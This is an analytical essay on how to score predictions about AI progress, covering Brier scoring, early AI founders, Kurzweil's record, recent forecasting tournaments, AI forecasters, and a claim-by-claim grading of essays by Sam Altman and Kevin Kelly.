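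Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honest forecasts. If events of some kind have a true probability q and a forecaster always states p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero when p equals q, so nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging. The second part is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it. Events with a 7 per cent chance happen about one time in fourteen, so one bad score can't show that 7 per cent was a foolish answer. A reader needs the average over many predictions to judge a forecaster.

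The same forecast may still earn an excellent score. Todd belongs to the LEAP panel, which asked a question with the same deadline, so his 7 per cent was probably his answer to it. Under the rule in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the answer is "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, credibly reports that AI found a solution or helped substantially. According to MathWorld, the institute won't consider a solution for a prize until at least two years after publication, which here means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

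Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, had noticed this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he put the chance for 2027 at only 2 per cent because of the two-year wait. He gave 40 per cent for 2030, about twice the panel's median. If the organisers require a prize, Mayland will score 0.0004 for 2027 and Todd 0.005. If they accept an earlier statement from the institute, the scores will be 0.96 and 0.86.

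Many mathematicians aren't waiting for the prize to call the problems solved. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) already lists Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI. 0.86 is the right score for judging whether Todd saw the event coming. He says he was wrong because he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights, which has nothing to do with the prize rules. Mayland's 2 per cent is mostly a prediction about the institute's procedures, and his 40 per cent for 2030 is a better guide to what he expected of AI.

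### Simon, Newell and Minsky

Collections of failed AI predictions usually start with Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, three founders of the field. Simon and Newell published four predictions in 1958, each with a ten-year deadline. Simon made a broader one in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Minsky made predictions in a 1967 textbook and, reportedly, to *Life* magazine in 1970.

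| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | Missed by between 8 and 28 years, depending on the judge |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | Too vague to date |
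| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | Missed, on any ordinary reading of "most" |
| Machines will be capable of "any work a man can do" (Simon) | 1985 | Missed, and still untrue in December 2026 |
| The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation (Minsky) | 1990s | Missed |
| A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years (Minsky, as *Life* quoted him) | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |

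The prediction about a theorem shows how much a score can depend on the judge. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a program that checked well over a thousand cases, but they had designed the proof themselves. Twenty years later a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had failed to solve since the 1930s. That was much closer to what Simon and Newell had described, though a strict judge could still question whether the result was important.

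Minsky said that *Life* had misquoted him, so a careful scorer would leave out the 1970 prediction, or at least mark it as doubtful, and rely on the sentence in Minsky's own book. The record is still poor without the 1970 prediction. A forecaster who always answered "not by then" would have been right about every prediction clear enough to judge.

These predictions make early AI researchers look worse than they were. People remember them because they failed so badly, and nobody has collected all the modest ones that came true. Sceptics of the time were sometimes wrong too. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, was right about the 1960s but wrong about what digital computers would eventually do.

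### Kurzweil's marks for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil is easier to score, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions in 1999 for specific years. Armstrong and colleagues divided those for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who judged them in random order. The volunteers could count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. One of them judged all 172, and together they made 531 assessments:

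| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

True and weakly true predictions make up 42 per cent of the total, or 48 per cent excluding the unclassifiable ones. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive for predictions made ten years ahead, many of them quite specific.

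Kurzweil's own count was very different. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that he claimed 102 successes out of 108 predictions. He called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. A later count gave him 127 out of 147.

Some of the gap comes from how each side divided up the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that personal computers in 2009 would come in many sizes and shapes, and that people would commonly wear them in clothing and jewellery. Only the first part came true, and the two parts could count as one prediction or two. Kurzweil also interpreted his own wording generously. He had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes, and he counted this as correct because a few such devices existed and he had never said they would be common. He also maintained that three-dimensional computer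 chips were in common use, although a market survey had projected that even in 2015 they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest.

Outside judges can be unfairly harsh. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an online account of the volunteers' results, notes that judges who misunderstand a prediction are more likely to mark it false, because most claims picked at random are false. Vague wording also lets generous and strict judges disagree without either making a mistake. These problems might explain a gap of ten or twenty percentage points, but are unlikely to explain one of fifty.

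Some of Kurzweil's successes also look less remarkable when compared with a simpler forecast. In 1990 he predicted that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and databases. IEEE Spectrum points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. A forecaster could have done well by predicting that this would spread, without any theory of accelerating returns.

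In 2020, 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 of his statements about 2019. They judged about half of the statements false and about a quarter true or weakly true. They unanimously rejected five, most of them about virtual reality, including a prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. They rated most accurate the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue, which the rival "nothing will change" forecast would also have got right.

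Within months, two of the predictions scored as failures had come true. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place at a distance, and the pandemic made that happen. The computing trends he described had made it possible, but he hadn't predicted the reason people did it. A scorer who picked a slightly later date would have counted both predictions as correct because of the pandemic.

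### What his 2029 date shows

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029, has not yet arrived. He expects researchers to have reverse-engineered the human brain by then and built an AI that can pass as human, and he has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that this AI will exist. In 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the date highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than a faint idea how to do it. The date looks far more reasonable now that several serious forecasters expect human-level AI at around that time.

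If he turns out to be right, his method will deserve part of the credit. He extrapolated the trend in computing power, and neural networks did need enormous amounts of it. But the rest of his account has held up badly. Engineers trained networks on text instead of reverse-engineering the brain, and those networks could hold a convincing conversation years before anyone understood the brain well enough to copy it.

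Some of the credit may also belong to luck. If 95 people each picked a year at random from the same century, about five of them would land in any given five-year period, and whoever came closest would look prescient. Kurzweil didn't pick at random, and he deserves some respect for keeping to his date when most experts thought it absurd. But he used much the same method for 2019, and a reader who credits it for 2029 should also count the 2019 predictions that failed against it.

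Armstrong and colleagues recommend paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgement. They think his self-assessment shows that he doesn't make good use of feedback, and someone who believes 94 per cent of his predictions succeeded has little reason to change how he makes them.

### Since 2022, mostly too slow

Unlike Simon and Minsky, who expected too much progress, recent forecasters have mostly expected too little. The evidence comes from several groups of forecasters. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Todd compares the LEAP panel's forecasts with later results and reports a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025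 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered an online survey covering only that year.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% (experts) and 2.3% (superforecasters), in 2022 | It did |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of the Millennium type | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
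| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in 2030 | 75% (median LEAP expert) and 50% (median member of the public), in 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (online survey) | $30.4 billion |
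| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (online survey) | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, end of 2025 | 88% (online survey) | 80.9% |

The tournament's superforecasters did badly on AI. On the Olympiad and three other tests, they assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred, while the experts assigned 24.6 per cent. If each result counts as a separate yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the score for always saying 50 per cent.

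General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people expected too much of green technology. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in either group failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

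The 2054 figure is the most striking error in the table. Researchers surveyed a year earlier had put a similar achievement 27 years away, in 2050, so the typical forecast moved later as the event approached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If these surveys did, their forecasts were still nearly three decades too late.

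Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who did. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Todd reports that Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A dismissal like that is also a forecast, and should count in a critic's record as a failed promise does in an enthusiast's.

Todd's title, "Almost everyone underestimated it", is a little too strong. The online survey was nearly exact about FrontierMath for 2025, and too optimistic about SWE-bench. Its respondents also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, which is an unusual view, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. Yet even these respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half.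 Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

The errors are not independent either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether progress would continue at the faster pace that began in 2024 or return to the old one. Anyone who expected the old pace was wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue together. Ten such misses are closer to one large mistake than to ten small ones, and they don't show that the same forecasters will underestimate progress next time. If progress suddenly stalled, people who had learned to make every forecast a little faster would also all be wrong at once.

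Todd's scoring calls for some caution because he chose which questions to show and was grading himself and his colleagues. He does report unflattering results, including the 7 per cent. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, since he expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd finds that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done quite well. For example, Mayland recalls Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. That would have been the middle of 2026, and the solution came that September, though from OpenAI.

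Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. He gave the remark a lot of weight, which is the main reason his forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median. Ignoring anyone with something to sell would have made his forecast worse. But nobody seems to have scored a complete list of what AI executives have said, and it is easy to find a few accurate predictions afterward. Promises about self-driving cars turned out much worse, by Rodney Brooks's count. The AI leaders' most important claim, that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, is mostly not due yet.

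In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, with the real ones. In February they estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress covered what the scenario fitted into about eight months. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

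The individual results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025 was 85 per cent, and the best model scored 74.5. Todd adds that the largest AI company in the scenario had $38 billion in annualised revenue by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

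Self-grading allows many choices, and Lifland and Kokotajlo are fairly open about theirs. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent in February, or 84 if they had used the median. They considered this a worse measure and put the less flattering figure first. On METR's time horizon, progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of their model, but only 66 per cent of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. The rule of using what the author first published makes 66 per cent the fairer mark for the forecast readers saw. The 104 per cent figure is still useful for judging whether the model works.

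The pace of 65 or 75 per cent mostly concerns the ordinary part of the scenario, in which companies sold better coding tools and earned more money in 2025. The scenario's unusual claim is that AI will automate AI research in 2027 and reach superintelligence within months. If events kept unfolding at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. But being right about revenue is only weak evidence that runaway progress will follow, and someone who had extended the trends of early 2025 might have predicted the same numbers just as well.

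### When experts' judgement deserves trust

The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions whose experts judge well with those whose experts judge badly. Armstrong and colleagues use his work to argue that the nature of the task matters more than the person doing it. Experts do better when what they are judging stays the same, the task repeats, they can break it into parts and check those parts objectively, and they are judging objects rather than behaviour. Above all, they need feedback, preferably soon. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can make and check hundreds of such forecasts a year.

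A prediction of when machines will reach human-level intelligence has almost none of these advantages. The event happens only once, the technology changes every few months, and the date depends on what investors, governments and engineers decide to do. A researcher who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2030 has gone a whole career without a result to learn from. Almost the only advantage of the task is that people expect some error.

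Armstrong and colleagues thought their own data confirmed this, but they were relying on a misread spreadsheet column, which Grace (2016) identified in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Shanteau's argument doesn't depend on that column.

Experts can make the task more like weather forecasting by splitting it into smaller predictions. New FrontierMath scores and company revenue figures come out every few months, so a forecaster can check predictions against them and adjust. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes in his earlier forecasts. He had given too little weight to the faster trend and misread benchmark scores. Early progress on a test is roughly proportional, so doubling a score from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as doubling it from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

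Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between how accurate people were in the short run and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A good record therefore did little to show whose long-range views to believe. Only 38 questions had been settled, so a connection could still appear. One question close to a threshold claim, due to be settled in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

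For a threshold claim, a track record is most useful as evidence of an author's habits. It can show whether the author states things clearly, admits mistakes and changes method after them. Good habits are a reason to read the author's next essay carefully, but not to accept the date it predicts.

### Machines that forecast

In 2026, AI systems became about as good at forecasting as skilled people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found the best systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regular test. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

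De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but is careful about the results, comparing them to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. "Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test didn't detect a difference. Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters, so it has the opposite interest. In early 2026, it objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that enthusiastic summaries left out important detail, and it argued for combining superforecasters with AI. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

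AI forecasters are well suited to ordinary questions. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week. His company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. With that much information, it can base nearly every step of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. It has many past elections and papal trips to draw on, but no past cases of superintelligence, because nobody has ever built one.

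So far, the success hasn't carried over to AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one by September, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Some of the experts he spoke to doubt that such misses show any special weakness, and a few years of fast progress can surprise a forecaster with sound methods. But the errors have gone in the same direction every year, and a good forecaster should have allowed for that by now.

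Good average performance can also hide poor performance in the areas that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time. But in some highly consequential areas, they were consistently too high or too low.

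Essays about superintelligence are also hard to score because many of their claims are conditional, such as the claim that if AI automates research, superintelligence will follow within a certain time. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Alexander's experts think the systems have improved but are still worse than the best people. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play again to see what difference it makes.

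Nobody can replay the arrival of superintelligence to test an AI forecaster, but a reader can still use one to help judge an essay. A prediction of superintelligence in 2030 usually depends on several less dramatic things happening first, such as a certain amount of new computing power being added by next summer. An AI forecaster can give a reasonable probability for each of these, and the reader will soon find out whether its forecasts were any good.

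## Two essays examined from start to finish

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on his blog in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argues that superintelligence is close and that living through its arrival will probably feel "impressive but manageable". Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau law, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017, that the belief in a coming superhuman AI has so little evidence behind it that it resembles a religion. Kelly's predictions have had nine years to be proved wrong and Altman's only eighteen months, so a comparison of their scores has to allow for the difference.

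### Altman's three dates

Altman makes all his dated claims about new abilities in one short paragraph, and he words each one less confidently than the last. He writes that 2025 "has seen" agents that can do real cognitive work, 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. The claim about agents is mostly a report on the previous six months, and only the claim about insights is a proper forecast. The claim about robots can't be proved wrong, because "may" allows for either outcome.

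Agents did some real work in 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent that year. Todd reports that AI was assisting with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of the year, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected, but assisting with a task is much less than doing a whole job. Agents given whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index that October nearly always failed. There was even less evidence when Altman wrote. The AI Futures Project has since said that it overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed people down. Altman's sentence is true only if "real cognitive work" means some useful tasks, rather than work that a client would pay a professional for.

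The forecast for 2026 came true, although Live Science reported a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes solution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, a person had the key idea. The October results are better evidence of insight because people contributed so little to them. Mowshowitz wrote that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error, leaving 719.

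Altman deserves more credit for this than a correct forecast usually earns, because the typical AI researcher had expected a result like Navier–Stokes to take decades longer. He could also see OpenAI's unreleased systems, which most of those researchers couldn't. But the best evidence is nearly all mathematical, and his essay goes on to discuss cures, materials and space travel. There is much less evidence for the forecast if "novel insights" means discoveries about the physical world.

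### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The fairest reading of Altman's claim about robots is that he meant a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place and do an ordinary job there. On a looser reading, the claim was true before he made it. Most of the industrial robots counted in Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) were already at work in 2025. He can't have meant those, because he wrote in the same essay that robots were not yet walking the streets. He also can't have meant any robot that folds laundry. *π0.5* (2025), which the robotics company Physical Intelligence published two months before the essay, describes robots that could already do that. It describes doing even a simple task in a new place with new objects as a bigger challenge.

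The robotics company Figure tested almost exactly this in September 2026. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco that its humanoid robots had never entered, and set the robots to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned no credit, and one safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, thinks the robots are still well short of being dependable. If each chore has a 56 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, a robot given three chores would finish them all less than one time in five.

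Figure ran the test itself and had trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere. Even so, the test partly addresses a complaint Brooks had made a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around, and that nobody had shown even a laboratory version of a robot that could get around in almost any American home. Figure used real homes, though Brooks would presumably still ask how many had stairs, pets and children.

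Sales are weaker evidence than they look. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, but theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the recent growth. In August, The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reported that up to 70 per cent of the humanoids China made in the first half of the year may have gone to robot-training centres. The magazine thought a commercial market was unlikely this decade. By 26 November it had published a briefing, *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), which said they would arrive "sooner than you think".

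Altman's larger argument needs far more robots than this. He imagines people building the first million humanoids the old-fashioned way, and those robots then mining the ore, driving the trucks and building more robots. The Economist quotes a bank's estimate that China could make about 450,000 a year by 2030. If output climbs steadily to that level from this year's expected 50,000, the total reaches a million around the end of 2030. But The Economist expects many of those machines to be "dim-witted", and a million robots can't go on to build more in the way Altman imagines if they can't run a mine.

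### What Altman left undated

Altman's essay opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) takes this to mean that AI has begun to improve itself. Later in the essay, Altman makes the milder claim that the help AI gives researchers is a "larval version" of self-improvement. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic dates from October 2025, four months after he wrote. His evidence was that scientists say they are two or three times more productive. Such self-reports tend to run high, which is a better objection than the one the economist Robin Hanson raised. He asked why the scientists' wages hadn't doubled or tripled, but pay can lag years behind output.

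Altman has also described the same threshold in ways that are hard to reconcile. In July 2026, *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea”* (Jucan, 2026) reported him as saying that we had reached the singularity. On 6 December he said on a podcast that we were "on the eve of" it. His first statement, about the event horizon, fits with the December one, since anything falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity, but the July statement doesn't fit. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so nobody can judge whether any of the three statements is correct.

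Some of the essay would be true of almost any future in which people are still alive. Altman writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", because people will still love their families and swim in lakes, but that they will probably be wildly different in other ways. Mowshowitz points out in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people did these things in 1000 BCE too.

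The promise that "we'll all get better stuff" depends on premises he doesn't defend. His plan is to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want in the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gives no reason to think anyone can solve alignment in time, and doesn't say who would make a company or a country share. Mowshowitz also finds the plan contradictory, because it would give users a lot of freedom while requiring the systems to act on what everyone collectively wants, which may differ from what a user wants. The promise can't be checked against results yet, because AI has had no large effect on growth or employment.

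The essay's reassurance about jobs begins "If history is any guide". According to APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Altman said in the December podcast that history is no longer a reliable reference. He was talking about the speed of discovery, but it is hard to see why history would still be a good guide to work if it no longer is one to discovery. In the same interview he said that he wasn't very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people, and that it would need limits.

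Critics disagree about Altman's motives. Mowshowitz calls the essay "basically wish fulfillment", and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound like "pitches". Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats the essay more kindly, as a serious attempt to inform and persuade. These views don't affect the mark for 2026, which depends on proofs. The essay itself contains better evidence of wishful thinking, because Altman gives dates for the abilities he looks forward to, but not for the loss of "whole classes of jobs" or the solution to alignment. His call for limits is evidence against wishful thinking, since he describes himself as a natural accelerationist and says the conclusion was hard to accept.

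### Kelly's five heresies

Kelly attributes five assumptions to people who expect a superhuman AI soon, and offers a "heresy" in reply to each.

1. AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate. Kelly replies that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.
2. We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own. He replies that people don't have one, and AI won't either.
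3. We can make human intelligence in silicon. He replies that cost will limit how well any other material can imitate human thinking.
4. Intelligence can expand without limit. He replies that its dimensions are finite.
5. A superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He replies that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly's objection to the phrase "smarter than humans" concerns its meaning. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus, when a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns. He is right that no single scale covers them all, but the comparison isn't meaningless, because a machine that beat us at every ability would be smarter than us however we weighted the abilities. Kelly seems to accept this, since he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which would make no sense if the comparison were meaningless.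 That prediction is the best sentence in the essay to score. It still holds in December 2026, as Epoch AI's trial of leading models on its own staff's work showed.

Kelly argues that AI won't be general by citing an engineer's maxim that every design involves trade-offs. He says a general-purpose unit therefore can't outperform specialised ones. Figure's experiment tests this claim. The company compared two robot models with the same design and the same training on the three chores. One had first learned from a huge, varied collection of recordings of human behaviour, and it succeeded 56 per cent of the time. The other, without that broad training, succeeded 9 per cent of the time. Kelly's maxim implies that improving one ability means sacrificing another, but here broad training made a robot better at specific chores. He could fairly answer that the broader model had far more data, and that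 a fixed machine built only to fold towels would beat both models at that task. The maxim seems sound for jobs that never change, but much weaker when the work varies.

Kelly argues that only something close to human tissue could produce "very human-like" thought at a reasonable cost. Today's chatbots are evidence against him if "very human-like" means able to do the same work, but not if it means thought that works the way ours does. Altman writes that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, which a human brain, running on roughly 20 watts, uses in about a minute. The figure leaves out the energy needed to train the model, and long tasks use far more, but the cost of silicon hasn't been the obstacle Kelly expected.

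### Growth, limits and "thinkism"

Kelly's clearest claim was about growth, and events have gone against it. He wrote that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially, and that AI would have to double in power at some regular interval to show otherwise. METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, has done that. The series begins with models from 2019, so Kelly's statement may well have been fair when he made it. He can still object that the length of a software task isn't intelligence, but he wrote "no matter how you measure it", so one good measure is enough to contradict him.

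Kelly had also asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence, and Kurzweil replied that AI advances one level at a time and that each level requires exponentially more computation. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion, since only the effort was growing exponentially. That is still a reasonable worry about the future, because companies have achieved the recent doublings by enormously increasing their spending.

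Kelly asks why our intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. The mathematics that machines did in 2026 makes this harder to believe but doesn't settle the question. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which adds up to a century of non-stop work by one agent. The machines may have done more thinking than people had, but none that people couldn't do.

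The last heresy has held up best. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He says nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking, and physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The big results of 2026 came in mathematics and cryptography, which need no laboratory, roughly as he would have predicted. Robots also fit his argument. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) shows that language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments, while one of the largest shared collections of robot data holds about a million recorded attempts at tasks. At a training centre The Economist visited, eight hours of a robot pouring coffee produced three hours of usable data.

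But in robotics, money can help get round the problem. The Economist cites an estimate that a versatile robot will need 100 million hours of training. Figure says it collects about 35 minutes of human activity every second. At that rate, reaching the total would take a little over five years. Recordings of people are less useful to a robot than recordings of robots, so the wait could be longer, or it could be shorter if Figure collects faster. A company can gather coffee-pouring data in thousands of places at once. It can't do that with ageing, where a single experiment may take years, so Kelly's argument is much stronger there.

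People who expect superhuman AI don't need most of the assumptions Kelly attributes to them. They don't need growth to have been exponential in 2017. They don't need machines to think as we do, and Kelly himself gives the reason when he observes that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. They can accept a limit on intelligence if it is well above our level. The assumption that AI will solve most of our problems matters to Altman, but not to somebody who fears that AI will take over, which is the scenario Kelly set out to answer. They do need machines to become better than people at enough of the abilities that matter, including AI research. Kelly's only replies to that are the maxim about trade-offs, the suggestion that human intelligence may already be at the maximum, and the point that inventing better minds takes experiments as well as thought.

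Kelly is attached to his own views too. He calls the belief religious and compares it to the cargo cults of Micronesia, but this describes the believers, and he could say it just as easily if they were right. The pleasant picture he prefers, of many strange and limited minds working alongside us, comes partly from his own recent book. He also predicts, with no more evidence than he allows his opponents, that AI will "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century. To his credit, he says he could be wrong. But he describes the chance of a singularity only as "greater than zero" and "highly unlikely", and a forecast without a numerical probability can't be given a Brier score.

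### The results in one table

The first five claims are Altman's and the rest are Kelly's.

| Claim | Resolution criterion | Hidden assumption | Evidence so far | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents did real cognitive work in 2025 | Agents finish useful tasks alone by the end of 2025 | Test tasks resemble paid work | 72.6% on simple computer tasks, 2.5% on freelance projects | True on a modest reading | Requiring professional quality |
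| 2026 will likely bring novel insights | New results from ideas that people didn't supply | Mathematics is enough | Navier–Stokes, and progress on 372 other problems | True in mathematics | Proof that people supplied the main ideas throughout |
| 2027 may bring robots that do real-world tasks | Ordinary jobs in unfamiliar places by the end of 2027, reliability not stated | Skills carry over to new homes | 56% of chores in 30 homes | Open, and "may" can't fail | Dependable robots on sale, or none by 2028 |
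| Takeoff has started | None given | AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder | Pace at Anthropic about doubled, from October 2025 | Can't be judged | A stated pace that counts as takeoff |
| We'll all get better stuff | No date or amount given | Somebody solves alignment, and owners share | No large effect on growth or jobs | Too early | Large gains, and figures on who gets them |
| "Smarter than humans" is meaningless, and no AI will do everything better | One system beats an average person at everything | Without a single scale, no comparison is possible | Strong mathematics, unreliable office work and housework | "Meaningless" is wrong, the prediction holds | One system that does it all |
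| General systems can't outperform specialised ones | Broad training doesn't improve a particular task | Abilities compete for a fixed budget | 56% with broad training, 9% without | Weakened | Narrow training winning on varied tasks |
| Cost will limit human-like thought in silicon | None, since "human-like" is undefined | Doing our work requires thinking as we do | A query uses about a brain-minute of energy | Depends on the definition | An agreed test of "human-like" |
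| AI isn't improving exponentially, and we may be near the limit | Some ability doubles at regular intervals | The record up to 2017 would continue | Time horizons keep doubling | Wrong about growth, open about the limit | A long stall near human level |
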